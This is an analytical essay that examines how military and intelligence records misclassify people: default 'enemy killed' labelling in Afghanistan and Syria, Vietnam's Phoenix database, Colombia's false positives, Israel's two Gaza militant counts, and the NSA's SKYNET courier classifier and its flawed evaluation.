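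Comparing the numbers suggests that the Director's rule did less than its wording implies. A quarter of 600 is about 150 "other militants" in 14 months, yet the official maximum for non-combatants of every kind over seven years is 116. If the official figures include those strikes, the government must have counted at least some people as combatants without knowing which group they belonged to. The figures probably do include them, because 473 strikes would be a lot without the CIA's campaign in Pakistan. However, Egan had told Savage that officials sometimes treated the Pakistani border region as part of "Afghanistan".

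One innocent explanation is that analysts can watch a man fire a rocket without knowing which group he belongs to. But if a man's presence in a suspicious compound was also enough evidence to count him as a combatant, the 2012 rule could have continued under the 2016 one. Savage asked Egan how officials would count a dead man if they knew only his age, sex and location. Egan replied that they looked at a variety of factors, but did not say what they did when they had no other information.

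### Operation Haymaker

The leaked slides on Operation Haymaker, a campaign by American special operations forces in the Afghan provinces of Kunar and Nuristan, give the clearest example of how such counting affects the figures. According to the source who supplied the slides, each mission was meant to find one person. The table in the slides covers five months in 2012.

| | Ground raids | Airstrikes |
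|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |
| People killed | 2 | 155, all entered as EKIA |

The success rate is the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions, so for airstrikes it is 19 ÷ 27, or 70%. Dividing the same 19 by the 155 dead gives 12%, the share of the dead who were the intended targets. An airstrike that killed only its target would count the same toward the success rate as one that also killed ten other people.

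The table does not show whether the 155 include the 19. If they don't, the strikes killed 174 people and the share falls to 11%, so the share is at most 12%. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* assumes that they do, which leaves at least 136 others. The Munib summary supports that reading, because its EKIA total includes the man the crew was aiming at.

The slides record 219 EKIA and at least 35 jackpots from airstrikes over the whole campaign, from January 2012 to February 2013. The Intercept counts the 35 as part of the 219, while Savage adds them to it. Savage also noticed that the military had classed none of the 219 as civilians or as people of unknown status.

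None of this shows how many of the other dead were fighters. A Taliban commander's bodyguards would be lawful targets under both the Red Cross and American tests, but his nephews might not be. The files contain almost nothing about who the others were, so nearly all of the EKIA entries could be right, or most could be wrong. It is hard to believe that they were all right. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, told The Intercept that drone strikes there were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft, and the source said that drones carried out most Haymaker airstrikes.

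The default rule does not appear in the slides either. It comes from the same unnamed source, an intelligence official who had worked on such missions and strongly opposed them. He said that unless evidence proved a dead person was not a military-age male, or was one but not an unlawful fighter, "They label them EKIA." Taken literally, this is broader than the 2012 rule, because it covers bodies whose age and sex nobody has established. He conceded that women and children might sometimes get the label, but thought the people killed in Haymaker were more likely to be groups of men or teenage boys. The Pentagon, the White House and Special Operations Command declined to comment to The Intercept. His account matches what other officials said about the CIA, which makes it more credible, but no published military document confirms it.

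By comparison, the raids led to the capture of 61 people, 48 of whom were not the people sought. Interrogators could ask those 48 who they were and what they did, but they could not question the 136 who had been killed.

### Two counts in Syria

On 19 July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan (2021) found in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* that the bombs had hit houses far from the front line, where farmers and their families were sheltering for the night. The report is an example of how the dead can be recorded as fighters because the attackers believed they were bombing fighters.

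The count at Baghuz, the Islamic State's last pocket of territory, is more revealing because the military published two versions. On 18 March 2019 an American jet bombed the site to support Syrian allies who were under attack. In the 2021 statement that Just Security annotated, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said the bombs hit at least 16 fighters, killed at least four civilians and wounded eight. It said it could not determine the status of more than 60 other casualties because video showed several armed women and at least one armed child there.

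The Army then reviewed the case again. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action* gives the Pentagon's figures from that review. The 73 casualties were 52 enemies killed and two wounded, and four civilians killed and 15 wounded. According to PBS's *Pentagon press secretary John Kirby holds news briefing*, 51 of the enemy dead were adult men and the other was a child. The review counted every man as an enemy and only women, girls and boys as civilians, and it left nobody's status undetermined.

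CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war, cited officials who had told the New York Times that the assessment classed all adult males at the site as fighters, armed or not. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022) reached the same conclusion about the review, and found no evidence that the reviewers had talked to anyone outside the military. The public summary, the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), lists 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video but gives no method for classifying the dead.

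Many of the men may well have been fighters, since as many as 200 of them had attacked that morning. But thousands of family members were also in the pocket, and a count that lists no man as a civilian seems more likely to reflect a rule that all men were combatants than evidence about each man.

Outside counts of civilian casualties are also much higher than the Pentagon's. Tritten (2022), in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*, reports that in one year the Pentagon recorded 108 civilian casualties in Afghanistan and a non-governmental organisation recorded 559. The label is only part of the reason for the gap, as officials also often doubted that the deaths in outside reports had happened.

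### The default as a labelling rule

Under the reported default, an unidentified person killed near the target is recorded as "enemy" if he appears to have been a man of fighting age. This reverses the legal presumption of civilian status. The table compares the default with the rule that the Director of National Intelligence described.

| What the analysts know about the dead man | Reported default | Director's stated rule |
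|---|---|---|
| He was firing at troops | Enemy | Combatant |
| He was near the target, and nothing else | Enemy | Non-combatant |
| He was near the target, and the evidence about him is evenly balanced | Enemy | Non-combatant |
| He was near the target, and was probably a farmer | Civilian if "probably" is enough; enemy if it takes explicit proof | Non-combatant |

The first three men get the same entry under the default, so anyone who later reads "enemy" cannot tell whether it reflects an observed act or a lack of information. The reader also cannot tell how many entries of each kind there are, which they would need to know to estimate how often the label is wrong. Because the entry doesn't record why the label was applied, a lawyer who rejects the default cannot find and correct the entries it produced.

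The Director's rule has the same defect in the other direction, since it groups people nobody could identify with people who were certainly civilians. It is safer if the aim is to avoid understating civilian deaths, but separating the two groups requires a third category, "unknown". In 2021, Central Command in effect used this category for more than 60 people killed at Baghuz, but the figures the Pentagon gave the next year did not include it.

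## What rewards and reporting routines do to the records

A default rule can distort a count even if everyone who applies it is honest and has nothing to gain. Armies have also rewarded units for high counts, and some agencies have opened a file on a person only after catching or killing him.

Records can mislead in three ways. In fabrication, someone reports an enemy fighter while knowing that the report is false. In default classification, someone follows a rule that counts unidentified people as enemies, as the reported rule for military-age males did. Records with no false entries can also mislead if they cover only the people that forces caught, who may differ greatly from the members of the group who escaped.

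### The Phoenix database

In the later years of the Vietnam War, the South Vietnamese government and its American advisers tried to dismantle the civilian side of the communist movement, which they called the Viet Cong infrastructure. This included party officials, tax collectors, propagandists, medical staff and organisers of village associations. The Phoenix programme, which began in 1968, gathered information about these people from dozens of separate police and intelligence efforts. Police, militia and army units carried out the arrests and killings. Local offices sent reports to a police data centre, where clerks put them on punch cards.

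An electronic copy of the final database survives and covers July 1970 to December 1972. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass 2015) analysed its entries on 73,712 suspects, with up to 45 facts about each. Officials called a suspect "neutralised" if government forces had killed or captured him or if he had defected. Of the 49,756 people neutralised, 22,215 were captured, 15,438 were killed and 12,103 defected. Nearly all the others were still at large.

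The database contains two kinds of record. Douglass had to work this out from instructions for an earlier system and from the pattern of empty fields.

| | Neutralisation record | Biographical record |
|---|---|---|
| When an office filled it in | After the person's death, capture or defection | While the person was at large |
| Number of suspects | 48,074 (65%) | 25,638 (35%) |
| Typical contents | Date, place, the force responsible, how it identified the person | Address, photograph, location of the dossier, arrest order |

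Clerks later updated only 6.6% of the biographical records to show a neutralisation, and Douglass suspects that some of those updates are coding errors. Douglass describes the biographical records as a growing wish list of the people analysts had bothered to enter, and they were only part of a much larger pool of dossiers and blacklists.

Each suspect also had a priority class based on their position in the movement. Class A covered full and probationary party members and anyone in a leadership or command role. Class B covered trained but voluntary members. Neither class corresponds to "combatant" in any legal sense. Some class A suspects commanded guerrillas, while others ran a party office, and most of the office-holders would be civilians under Melzer's test.

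About half of the people neutralised were in class B, and slightly more than half had not been on any list beforehand. Defectors partly explain the number of unlisted people. Roughly 70% of defectors were previously unknown, which is unsurprising, since they could walk into a government office without anyone having looked for them. Among the people whom government forces killed or captured, more than half had been on a list. But only about a third of those killings and captures came from operations aimed at the particular person. Most of the rest were incidental to ordinary patrols and sweeps. Some units found suspects on their own and told the Phoenix offices afterwards.

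The case of To Van Xiem, an official in a communist farmers' association, shows how the routine worked. He defected in March 1971, citing hardship and short rations. He was on no blacklist, and the authorities confirmed his identity from his own confession. Four days later they entered him in the database as a neutralisation. The entry seems to be correct, and a 30-page interrogation report supports it. The report also lists 52 other people, any of whom might have become a suspect because of what he said.

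The dead could not confess, and Douglass's figures imply that about 6,100 of them, some 40% of all those entered as killed, had been on no list. Whatever linked these people to the movement came to light when they died or later. It may have been a document in a pocket, which is decent evidence, or only an informer's word. Douglass points out that for previously unknown people, the source that confirmed their identity may also have been the one that first made them suspects. A reviewer therefore has no earlier, independent suspicion to compare with the entry.

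Pressure to meet targets could have made this worse. Douglass mentions that national guidelines influenced Phoenix's targeting goals, but does not measure their effect on the entries. An office with a quota could fill it more easily with village volunteers than with provincial leaders. The large share of class B suspects fits that explanation, but it also fits a movement that had many more volunteers than leaders, and nobody has an independent list of members to settle the question.

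Quotas in American combat units are better documented. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) draws on histories of the war that describe "production quotas" for bodies and systems of debit and credit for comparing units. One soldier recalled that men with confirmed kills got three days at the beach. Another said the rule of thumb in the bush was "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC". This rule classified the Vietnamese dead as enemy by default, and the quotas gave soldiers a reason to apply it broadly. But conventional American forces contributed few entries to the Phoenix database, so their habits may not have shaped it.

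Douglass found some evidence that officials did not invent the records wholesale. People with similar jobs in the movement had similar profiles and met similar fates, even though the calculation that grouped them did not use their jobs. Guerrillas were likely to die, for example, while people in supply and courier work were mostly arrested. Douglass remarks that if officials were making up the data, they were doing it consistently. Many individual records could still be wrong, for example if an informer named a villager out of spite and a clerk then gave the villager a plausible job code.

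The selection problem would remain even if every entry were right. The shares below come from Douglass's cross-tabulations and are approximate.

| | Among people neutralised | Among people at large |
|---|---|---|
| Class B | 49% | 22% |
| Women | 27% | 14% |
| Full party members | 23% | 45% |
| On no list beforehand | 51% | None, by definition |

Neither group is a fair sample of the movement, because the neutralised were those the security forces could reach and the people at large were those analysts thought worth a file. The typical member would appear to be a low-ranking volunteer, often a woman, in the first group and a male party official in the second.

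### Colombia's false positives

Between 2002 and 2008 Colombian army units killed thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombians call the victims *falsos positivos*, or "false positives". Soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, killed them, and put weapons beside the bodies. They often chose petty criminals, homeless people or the mentally ill. In some photographs in the magazine Semana, a victim wore his right boot on his left foot or had a gun's magazine stuffed inside a boot.

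The soldiers had to know that these reports were false, which makes this the clearest case of fabrication. It is also difficult to detect from the paperwork, because whoever wrote the report had supplied the rifle that an auditor would look for to confirm that the dead man was a guerrilla.

Colombia's peace tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), has repeatedly raised its count of victims. In April 2026 the count rose from 6,402 to 7,837, partly because the tribunal widened the period from 2002–2008 to 1990–2016 (Dorado Suaza, *Colombia's JEP increases number of 'false positive' killings to 7,837*, 2026). The tribunal's president expected it to rise further because soldiers were confessing to killings that nobody had investigated. In November the tribunal added 124 victims, bringing the total to 7,961 (El Espectador, *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*, 2026).

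The tribunal's analysts compiled the names of the 7,961 victims from official and private databases, reports and testimony. The judges have established the time, place and manner of death for a smaller number. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) puts that number at 2,702 people killed in 1,625 incidents between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 deaths in 2007. The tribunal concluded that from 2005 to 2008 a de facto policy made combat kills the main indicator of military success. It named ten retired generals among those most responsible. Three of them face adversarial proceedings and have repeatedly refused to acknowledge responsibility.

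These totals leave out genuine combat deaths, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the army's reports were false. Two of the tribunal's regional investigations provide estimates. JEP (2025) examined what it calls a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast had reported as operational results, and found that 604 of them, almost 76%, were unlawful. In the southern department of Huila, JEP (2023) found that 192 of 264 reported deaths, or 73%, were killings of people who were not in combat. If "killed in combat" is the label, its precision was at most about 24% in the first set of units and 27% in the second. The tribunal had chosen to investigate these units, so the national share of unlawful killings was probably lower.

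Even here the definition matters a little. If soldiers execute a captured guerrilla and report him as killed in combat, that is also a false positive, both in law and as Acemoglu and colleagues use the term. The record is then wrong about how he died, even though he was a guerrilla. The evidence that soldiers usually picked people they knew to be outsiders suggests that such cases were a small minority.

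### What the incentive study measured

President Álvaro Uribe took office in 2002 promising to defeat the guerrillas, and the army began rewarding units for kills with money, leave, medals and promotion. A secret order, Directive 29 of November 2005, set out payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the order did not explicitly exclude soldiers, and some received it. The order limited payments for top leaders to 15 but set no limit for low-ranking guerrillas. Nobody had to authorise an operation in advance, and units could justify a killing with intelligence they obtained afterwards.

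Acemoglu and colleagues start from a simple model of an officer's pay, broadly understood to include promotion and leave:

reward = fixed pay + π × s × (q_T + α × q_F)

Here q_T rises with the number of guerrillas killed and q_F with the number of civilians killed. The strength of the incentive is s, and π is how much the officer cares about it. The term α, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how easily the officer can pass off dead civilians as guerrillas, and strong courts keep it low. If α is above zero, a larger s gives the officer a reason to kill civilians deliberately as well as to fight harder.

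The model can also help separate murder from the accidental civilian deaths that come with more fighting. Both should rise when incentives rise. But if units are deliberately faking kills, the fakes should rise most where courts are weak, while real guerrilla deaths need not follow this pattern.

To test this, the economists compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, treating 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong incentives. They took their counts of killings from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that collects reports from clergy and newspapers, because official figures were suspect. Their proxy for weak courts was the share of complaints against public servants that concerned judicial officials. Their proxy for career ambition was the rank of brigade commanders. The army had grown so fast that it was appointing colonels to posts that generals usually held. Colonels had far more to gain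 from a good record, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career.

An average municipality had 0.010 false-positive incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 during the incentive period and 0.007 afterwards. Incidents in which the army killed real guerrillas barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.44, and the number of guerrillas killed in them fell. False positives rose significantly more where colonels commanded a larger share of brigades and where courts were weaker. Real guerrilla deaths did not rise more where courts were weaker, which is evidence against the idea that the civilian deaths were mostly accidents.

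These effects are modest. By the study's estimates, replacing all the colonels with generals would have cut false positives by about 6–7%, and reducing judicial inefficiency to its minimum would have cut them by about 10%. Most of the thirteenfold increase happened everywhere, regardless of who was in command. Its timing is consistent with the incentives, but also with anything else that changed across Colombia in those years, and the economists say their estimates do not correspond to causal effects. Without control variables, the result for colonels is smaller and statistically insignificant.

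According to the study, colonels ran even more brigades after 2008, yet the killings almost stopped. This is a good argument against the idea that colonels were just worse at controlling their troops. But the end of the rewards coincided with a national scandal over 22 men whom soldiers had abducted from Soacha, near Bogotá, and murdered. Fear of prosecution may have done as much to stop the killings as the loss of bonuses.

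Individual cases strengthen the regression evidence of a link with rewards. Colonel Borja, who confessed to 57 false positives, testified that his brigade commander set targets for kills and wanted to top the national ranking. When a general took over the brigade and investigated, its reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year. The tribunal's first judgment on false positives, in September 2025, also pointed to institutional incentives and operational pressure, according to the Comisión Colombiana de Juristas, a human rights group.

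The official national totals had become implausible by then. According to those totals, more than 50,000 guerrillas had died, been captured or laid down their arms from 2002 to 2007, though their estimated strength was about 15,000. New recruits might explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

### Two Israeli counts

The Israeli army had two counts of militants killed in Gaza, one almost twice the other, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian. By late 2024 the army's Southern Command estimated, without a list of names, that its forces had killed around 17,000. In May 2025 the Military Intelligence Directorate's classified database listed about 8,900 dead, 7,330 of them certain and 1,570 probable.

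The higher figure relied mostly on commanders' field reports. A security official told the reporters that at the start of the war the army depended on "commanders saying 'I killed five terrorists'", and that the method later changed. The intelligence directorate counts person by person, starting with 47,653 names of people it considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and attaches a specific piece of intelligence to each death it regards as certain.

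Some commanders' reports seem to have been badly wrong. A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." He added that if the brigade's reports were right, the army had killed 200% of the Hamas operatives in the area.

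It is unclear whether this was fabrication or default classification. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former ombudsman for soldiers' complaints, attributes it to lying and says the army treated more killing as more success. The head of the army's signals intelligence unit circulated a daily graph of militants killed, which one source compared to watching a football game. But an officer who sincerely counted everyone his men shot in a certain area as an enemy would file the same report as one who lied. Unarmed people can be members of an armed group, so the officer's testimony does not by itself prove that the other 98 were civilians.

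Most of the named list's problems make it too short. It leaves out members whom nobody could identify by name, perhaps because they died under rubble. It also omits Gazans who fought without formally belonging to either group, and Hamas's political officials, whom Israel regards as targets although they would normally be civilians in law. An unlisted fighter in Gaza would not enter the Israeli count, whereas Phoenix clerks could add a person whom no list had named.

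The list may also be too long because it may include people who did not fight. According to the sources, the directorate built it from the groups' internal documents, which the reporters could not verify. A military wing may have cooks and clerks on its books, so confirming that a listed man is dead does not establish what he did. Who counts as a "Hamas operative" is also disputed in the case of Lavender, an Israeli system that scored Gaza's residents as possible militants.

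These omissions affect the 83% in the headline. The reporters divided 8,900 by the Gaza Health Ministry's toll at the time, about 53,000, to get a militant share of 17%, and they counted everyone else as a civilian. This is also a default classification, in line with the legal presumption that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt. Each additional 1,000 unidentified fighters among the dead would lower the civilian share by about two percentage points. But the ministry's toll probably missed many deaths, and counting them could raise the share.

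The army confirmed that the database exists. In its first reply to the reporters, at the end of July 2025, it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, but gave no others. Its spokesperson did not immediately respond when asked why the answers differed. Muhammad Shehada, a Palestinian analyst, said that Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials had privately estimated in December 2024 that about 6,500 of their members had died, including members of the political wing. That estimate is closer to the directorate's number than to Southern Command's, though armed groups may also have reasons to understate their losses.

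The two counts differ by about 8,100 people. Some were probably fighters whom nobody could name, and others were civilians whom a commander had lied about or counted as enemies by habit. Southern Command's estimate came without names, so nobody can tell from the two counts how many people belong to each group.

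## A documented case: the NSA's search for couriers

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was trying to train a computer to recognise al-Qaeda's couriers by how they used their phones, in a programme called SKYNET. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two presentations about it, which The Intercept (2015) published. They describe in unusual detail where the training labels came from. The source was surveillance files, not strike reports.

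Couriers mattered because they could lead to al-Qaeda's leaders. A year earlier, the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier, partly through the courier's calling patterns.

### Seven phones and 100,000 others

The main presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), examines whether engineers can find other selectors that behave like a "handful of courier selectors". A selector is an identifier such as a phone number or an email address. Brand (2016), then a member of a federal privacy board, explained to the Senate that to "task" a selector under a related surveillance law is to start collecting its communications.

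The engineers had metadata on about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The metadata included things like whom a phone called and which mast it was near, but not what anyone said. They used it to calculate 80 features for each phone, describing its owner's daily routine, contacts and travel. The courier phones connected to more masts than typical Pakistani phones, so their owners probably travelled more.

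The positive examples were seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card's identity, taken from known couriers. The engineers described them as selectors "that we were provided", so somebody else had decided that these were couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. The presentation does not record who decided, or on what evidence. The seven pairs may belong to fewer than seven men, since SIM-swapping was one habit analysts associated with couriers.

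"Courier" is not a legal category. Under Melzer's test, a man who takes an order for an ambush to the fighters who will carry it out is probably participating directly in hostilities, while one who takes letters from a leader to the leader's family is probably a civilian. Under the American test, both would probably be members of the group, because they act on its orders and use its clandestine routes. The model could not learn Melzer's distinction, because all seven examples had the same label whatever the men were carrying.

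The engineers had no list of confirmed non-couriers, so they drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that these were "nontargets", an approach statisticians call positive-unlabelled learning. The assumption is reasonable for training because couriers are rare. If 2,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the random sample would contain about four.

In early experiments the detector had an error rate of 10–20% at the threshold where it missed couriers as often as it flagged other people. It did much worse once the engineers compared the couriers only with phones that had been in Pakistan, had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. Presumably the earlier comparison group had included phones easier to tell apart from a courier's.

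### How the engineers tested it

The engineers used a leave-one-out test because they had only seven positive examples, too few to set many aside. They hid one courier phone, trained the model on the other six and the random phones, and checked how high the model scored the hidden one. They repeated this for each of the seven.

The NSA's first model averaged the couriers' features and scored each phone by how close it was to that average. To find half the couriers, it had to flag at least 20% of the random phones, which would be 11 million phones across Pakistan.

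The engineers then tried a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 40 masts in a week or made fewer than two calls a day (both examples are invented). The computer builds each tree from a different random part of the data, so the trees make different mistakes. A phone's score is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

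The forest did far better. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The engineers called this a "very low" false alarm rate, "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

The figures depend on very little data. A 50% miss rate would mean finding three and a half of the seven phones, so it must be an estimate between the rates for finding three and finding four. If the forest found four, a standard 95% interval for the share it would find among similar couriers runs from about 18% to 90%. That interval assumes the seven were independent of each other, and they may not have been.

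Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was harsher. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* repeats his remark that the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit" if it used the same records for training and testing. That is not quite fair to the test of the couriers, because the engineers left each courier out of the training data before scoring it, but it may be fair to the test of the random phones. The engineers trained on 100,000 of these phones and reported false alarms on a test set of 100,000, without making clear whether the two sets were the same. A forest tends to give low scores to phones it was trained to call nontargets, so reusing them would make the false alarm rate look lower than it was.

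Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that he objected to the validation and to the training data, which he considered too small and unrepresentative.

### Searching for the word "courier"

To get more positive examples, the engineers searched Anchory, an archive of intelligence reports, for documents containing both "courier" and "S2I11", which appears to be the code of an NSA office. They extracted the phone identifiers and removed any that were not mobile numbers. They kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns in SmartTracker, a tool for following phones' movements. The presentation does not include a count of the identifiers they added.

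A phone number in a report about a courier might belong to the courier, but it might also belong to his brother, his landlord or someone the analyst had ruled out. The engineers did not mention reading the reports to check whose number it was. The search therefore produced a proxy label, which recorded that a number appeared in a report containing the word "courier" and that its owner travelled in a way someone found interesting.

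After adding these phones, the engineers reported that the false alarm rate had fallen from 0.18% to 0.008%, again with half the couriers missed. They presented this as a simple improvement. Although they did not discuss the possibility, the result may be partly circular, because they had used travel to choose the new positives and travel was one of the main things the model measured. A model trained on such examples will learn that couriers have interesting travel patterns, whether or not most couriers do, and would probably miss a courier who never left Peshawar.

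How much the circularity inflated the result depends on which phones the engineers hid in the second test. If they hid some of the new phones, the test was easy, because they had selected those phones for the behaviour the model was meant to detect. If they hid only the original seven, the improvement is better evidence, because the new examples helped the model find phones labelled by a different process. The slide's title, which refers to adding selectors "to the training data", suggests that they hid only the seven. Even then, the people who identified the seven may have relied on travel too. The companion presentation, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), contains a rough map of a courier's route "as described by the targets", and suggests searching for people who travel from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back.

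The new rate is also based on a small count. In a sample of 100,000 random phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18% is 180 phones, and 0.008% is eight. If the sample included four real couriers and the model found two of them, two of the eight "false" alarms would have been correct.

Another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when the engineers added the new phones, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It is the average of one divided by each courier's position in the ranked list, so a model that always put the hidden courier first would score 1. The engineers' concluding slide gives the new false alarm rate but lists the mean reciprocal rank as about 1/10, which matches the older model.

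### What "tasked" measures

The engineers also ran the models on all 55 million selectors. They had no list of true couriers for comparison, so they counted how many of the top-scoring phones the agency had already tasked.

| Model | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Tasked phones in the top 100 | Tasked phones in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.13 (expected) | 0.64 (expected) |
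| Random forest, seven courier phones | 0.18% | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, seven courier phones plus keyword search | 0.008% | 6 | 21 |

The engineers reported a 7-fold improvement over chance for the first forest and a 46-fold improvement for the second, dividing the number of tasked phones in each top 100 by the 0.13 expected by chance. The 7-fold figure rests on a single phone, and random guessing would find at least one about 12% of the time. The first forest's five tasked phones in the top 500 are much harder to explain by luck, as are the second forest's six in the top 100 and 21 in the top 500. The forests had clearly detected something that also interested NSA analysts.

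A tasked phone is just one that the agency had decided to monitor. Some of the names visible on the slide belonged to people whom the agency linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, but others belonged to members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and one entry read only "Sikh Extremist". The expected figures also imply that the agency was tasking about 0.13% of the phones in the comparison. If that rate held for all 55 million phones, the agency was tasking about 70,000, far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda's leaders could plausibly have had.

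Analysts may also have tasked some phones because of the travel patterns that the model later scored highly. The companion presentation describes searching for these patterns and passing the results to analysts, so the count of tasked phones may not be an independent check on the model.

Some of the tasked phones could have been training examples. Agencies tend to monitor numbers that appear in their reports about couriers, and a forest usually gives its highest scores to the examples it learned from. The first forest's top 100 included only one tasked phone, which suggests that the engineers had excluded the original seven or that those phones were no longer in use. It is unclear whether the engineers also excluded the phones found by the keyword search.

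The engineers took the 21 tasked phones in the top 500 as a sign that they were "on the right track". They also described finding many *untasked* phones with interesting travel patterns as discoveries. Because they counted both kinds of phone as successes, few results could have counted against their method. If analysts then tasked the new phones, the next evaluation would count them as hits too. The engineers were more careful in their conclusion, where they called the results preliminary and said only that the number of tasked phones was "hopefully indicative" of good performance.

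### How many flagged phones would belong to couriers

Across 55 million phone selectors, a false alarm rate of 0.18% gives about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% gives about 4,400. Calculating the precision also requires the number of real couriers, which nobody outside the agency knows and the agency itself may not have known.

Suppose there were 2,000. A model that misses half of them finds 1,000, so the precision is

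1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99,000) = 1%

at the higher false alarm rate, and

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 4,400) ≈ 19%

at the lower one. The result depends heavily on the assumed number.

| Assumed courier phones | Found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 19% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 69% |

Al-Qaeda's senior leaders probably had far fewer than 2,000 couriers, so the top row is closer to the truth if "courier" keeps the narrow meaning it had in the seven original labels. The bottom row is plausible only under a much looser definition, such as anyone who moves money, messages or goods for any militant group in the region. The keyword search probably loosened the definition, because a "courier" in a report need not be someone who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders.

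The second column of precision figures is also less certain than the first because it relies on those eight false alarms. Given sampling error alone, the number of false alarms across the country could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

Nextgov repeated an estimate that the system could have mislabelled about 99,000 people. The arithmetic is correct for the first forest at one threshold, but the figure counts selectors, and one person may use several. There is also no sign that the agency flagged everyone above the threshold. The engineers looked at the top 100 and the top 500 of the ranked list, where precision is usually higher. Even so, 94 of the top 100 phones ranked by the better model were not tasked, and nobody has published what happened to them.

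### The journalist at the top of the list

One slide attributes the highest score among phone selectors that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore to "PROB" (probably) Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. The slide shows his photograph and a number from a US government database of suspected terrorists. It lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and as an employee of Al Jazeera.

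Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, and his job required him to travel to meet militants. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2015) warned against treating a respected journalist's legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. Letters found in bin Laden's house also support Zaidan's account, because they suggest that bin Laden regarded him as a useful outsider. In one from 2010, bin Laden worried that someone might hide a tracking chip in Zaidan's belongings, and in another he asked his deputies to collect Zaidan's questions for a documentary.

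Zaidan's score was separate from his label, "member of al-Qaeda." The score may have correctly shown that his phone behaved like a courier's, since a reporter who covers militants will visit some of the same towns. The label probably came first. The Intercept pointed out that his number in the terrorism database implies that the government already had a file on him. The engineers, who presented him as an example of the system's abilities, appear to have taken the existing label as confirmation of the score. The slide gives no evidence for the label, and if the label was wrong, they were presenting a mistake as a success. Interviewing a group's leaders does not make a journalist a member under either the Red Cross test or the American one.

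In August 2025 Syria's transitional president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, appointed Zaidan as media adviser. Jordan Daily reported that analysts saw the appointment as a possible opening to the Muslim Brotherhood, or at least to "one of its former figures". Their view fits the part of the label about the Brotherhood, which Zaidan had denied, but the appointment is not evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda in 2012.

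"If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he said of the label in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015). He also feared that someone else might attack him and let America take the blame.

### The claim that SKYNET killed thousands

After a 2016 article by the technology site Ars Technica, the claim spread that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. According to Nextgov's summary of the article, the system could have mislabelled thousands of Pakistanis, and the NSA could potentially use it to target drone strikes. Mislabelling on that scale is plausible at some thresholds, but there is much less evidence that it led to killings.

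A connection to drone strikes is plausible. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Other documents from Snowden show that the United States often identified drone targets partly by analysing metadata and tracking phones. In a signature strike, a suspicious pattern of behaviour could sometimes be enough to make someone a target.

But neither presentation describes a strike or a nomination to a target list. The main one reports preliminary results from an experiment. The companion presentation includes a "human in the loop" who analyses and evaluates the travel reports and decides which to follow up. Another leaked NSA presentation, *GHOSTMACHINE*, published by The Intercept, describes using similar analysis of behaviour to sort hundreds or thousands of selectors quickly before further checks. The next step for a high-scoring phone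 was therefore probably surveillance. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm's role was probably advisory, though he was guessing from how such systems usually work.

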